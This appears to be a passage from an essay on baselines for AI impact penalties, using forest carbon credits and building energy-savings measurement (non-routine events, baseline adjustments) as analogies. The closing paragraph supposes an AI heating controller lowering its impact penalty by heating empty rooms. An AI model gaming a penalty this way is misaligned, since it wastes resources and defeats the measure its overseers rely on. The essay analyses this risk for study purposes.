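Swinfield and colleagues recommend issuing credits only after comparing a project with matched areas over the same period. This would capture changes that a forecast misses. But West and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately degrade the comparison areas to make a project look better.

A company that builds an AI system and also chooses how to measure its impact has the same incentive to choose a favourable baseline. With a penalty or a limit, the favourable baseline is the one closest to what the system will do anyway. The company could try several world models or definitions of the no-op and report the one with the smallest deviation. We can infer little about the size of the error in a model of a power grid from the factor of 10.7 found for forests. The best check may also be unavailable for AI, because forest researchers can find similar land without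 a project, but there may be no comparable town without the AI system.

### Energy savings in buildings

Owners who insulate a building or replace its equipment often want to know how much energy this saved. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) describes a standard method. Engineers record daily consumption for about a year before the retrofit and fit a statistical model to it. Afterwards, the model estimates what the building would have used without the retrofit:

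$$\text{savings} = \text{modelled use without the retrofit} - \text{metered use}.$$

This is also an inaction baseline, but the model uses the weather measured after the retrofit, so a cold winter doesn't look like a failed project. Using the measured weather is safe because insulating a building doesn't change the weather.

The model holds other features of the building fixed. Touzani, Ravache and colleagues use the term "non-routine events" for changes in energy use that the retrofit didn't cause and the model's variables don't cover. Earni (2021) gives renovations, expansions and added or removed equipment as examples. These events make the baseline wrong, so the fall in consumption when a tenant moves out looks like a saving, and the rise when a new tenant installs a room full of servers looks like a loss.

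Engineers can test a baseline model on buildings that had no retrofit, much as Rau and colleagues tested forecasts on forests without projects. For a building that did have one, they look for periods when the meter and the model suddenly disagree. The Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal agency, gives an example in which daytime energy use was 17% below the model's prediction from 12 to 23 May. Over a whole year, those twelve days would add at most

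$$0.17 \times \frac{12}{365} \approx 0.6\%$$

to the apparent savings, if consumption was otherwise even. If the same change lasted all year, the false saving could approach 17%. This is the size of one event, not a typical error for such models.

Engineers correct for these events by adjusting the baseline. In a worked case in *Development and application of a machine learning supported methodology* (2018), a site's floor area grew by 20%, which increased the need for cooling. Suppose the model predicts 1,000 units of energy use for such a site and the meter records 1,080. Without an adjustment, the retrofit seems to have increased energy use by 80 units. If energy use rises in proportion to floor area, the adjusted baseline is 1,200 and the retrofit saved 120.

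In the worked case, the estimated savings are 604,527 kilowatt-hours, with an uncertainty range whose width depends on how well the model fitted the data from before the retrofit. A model that fits an unchanged building very well can therefore have a narrow range even if someone later adds a wing that the model doesn't account for.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the use of many buildings at once. EVO (2021), which publishes a leading protocol for measuring energy savings, said engineers could pause the measurement, add new variables to the baseline model, build a separate model of the event, or base payments on something other than energy savings. Choosing the last option means accepting that the baseline can't be used to set payments.

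Each adjustment also requires a judgement about cause. Suppose new insulation makes a room damp and the tenants buy a dehumidifier. The purchase looks like a non-routine event, but the retrofit caused it, so adjusting for it would hide a real effect. A contractor paid for savings also has a reason to adjust for increases in consumption but not for decreases. One safeguard is to set the rules in advance. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Site-Level NMEC Guidance for Program M&V Plans* (2020) includes the treatment of non-routine adjustments and tests of the model's fit in the measurement plan.

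The buildings show how an omitted variable can produce false impact even when the model fits past data well, and the same error can occur in an AI system's baseline. They don't show how the system would respond to that error. Insulation can't react to a gap between metered and predicted energy use, so engineers have time to investigate it. A heating controller with an impact penalty could close the gap itself. If the building used 17% less energy than predicted because a tenant had left, the controller could lower its penalty by heating the empty rooms.
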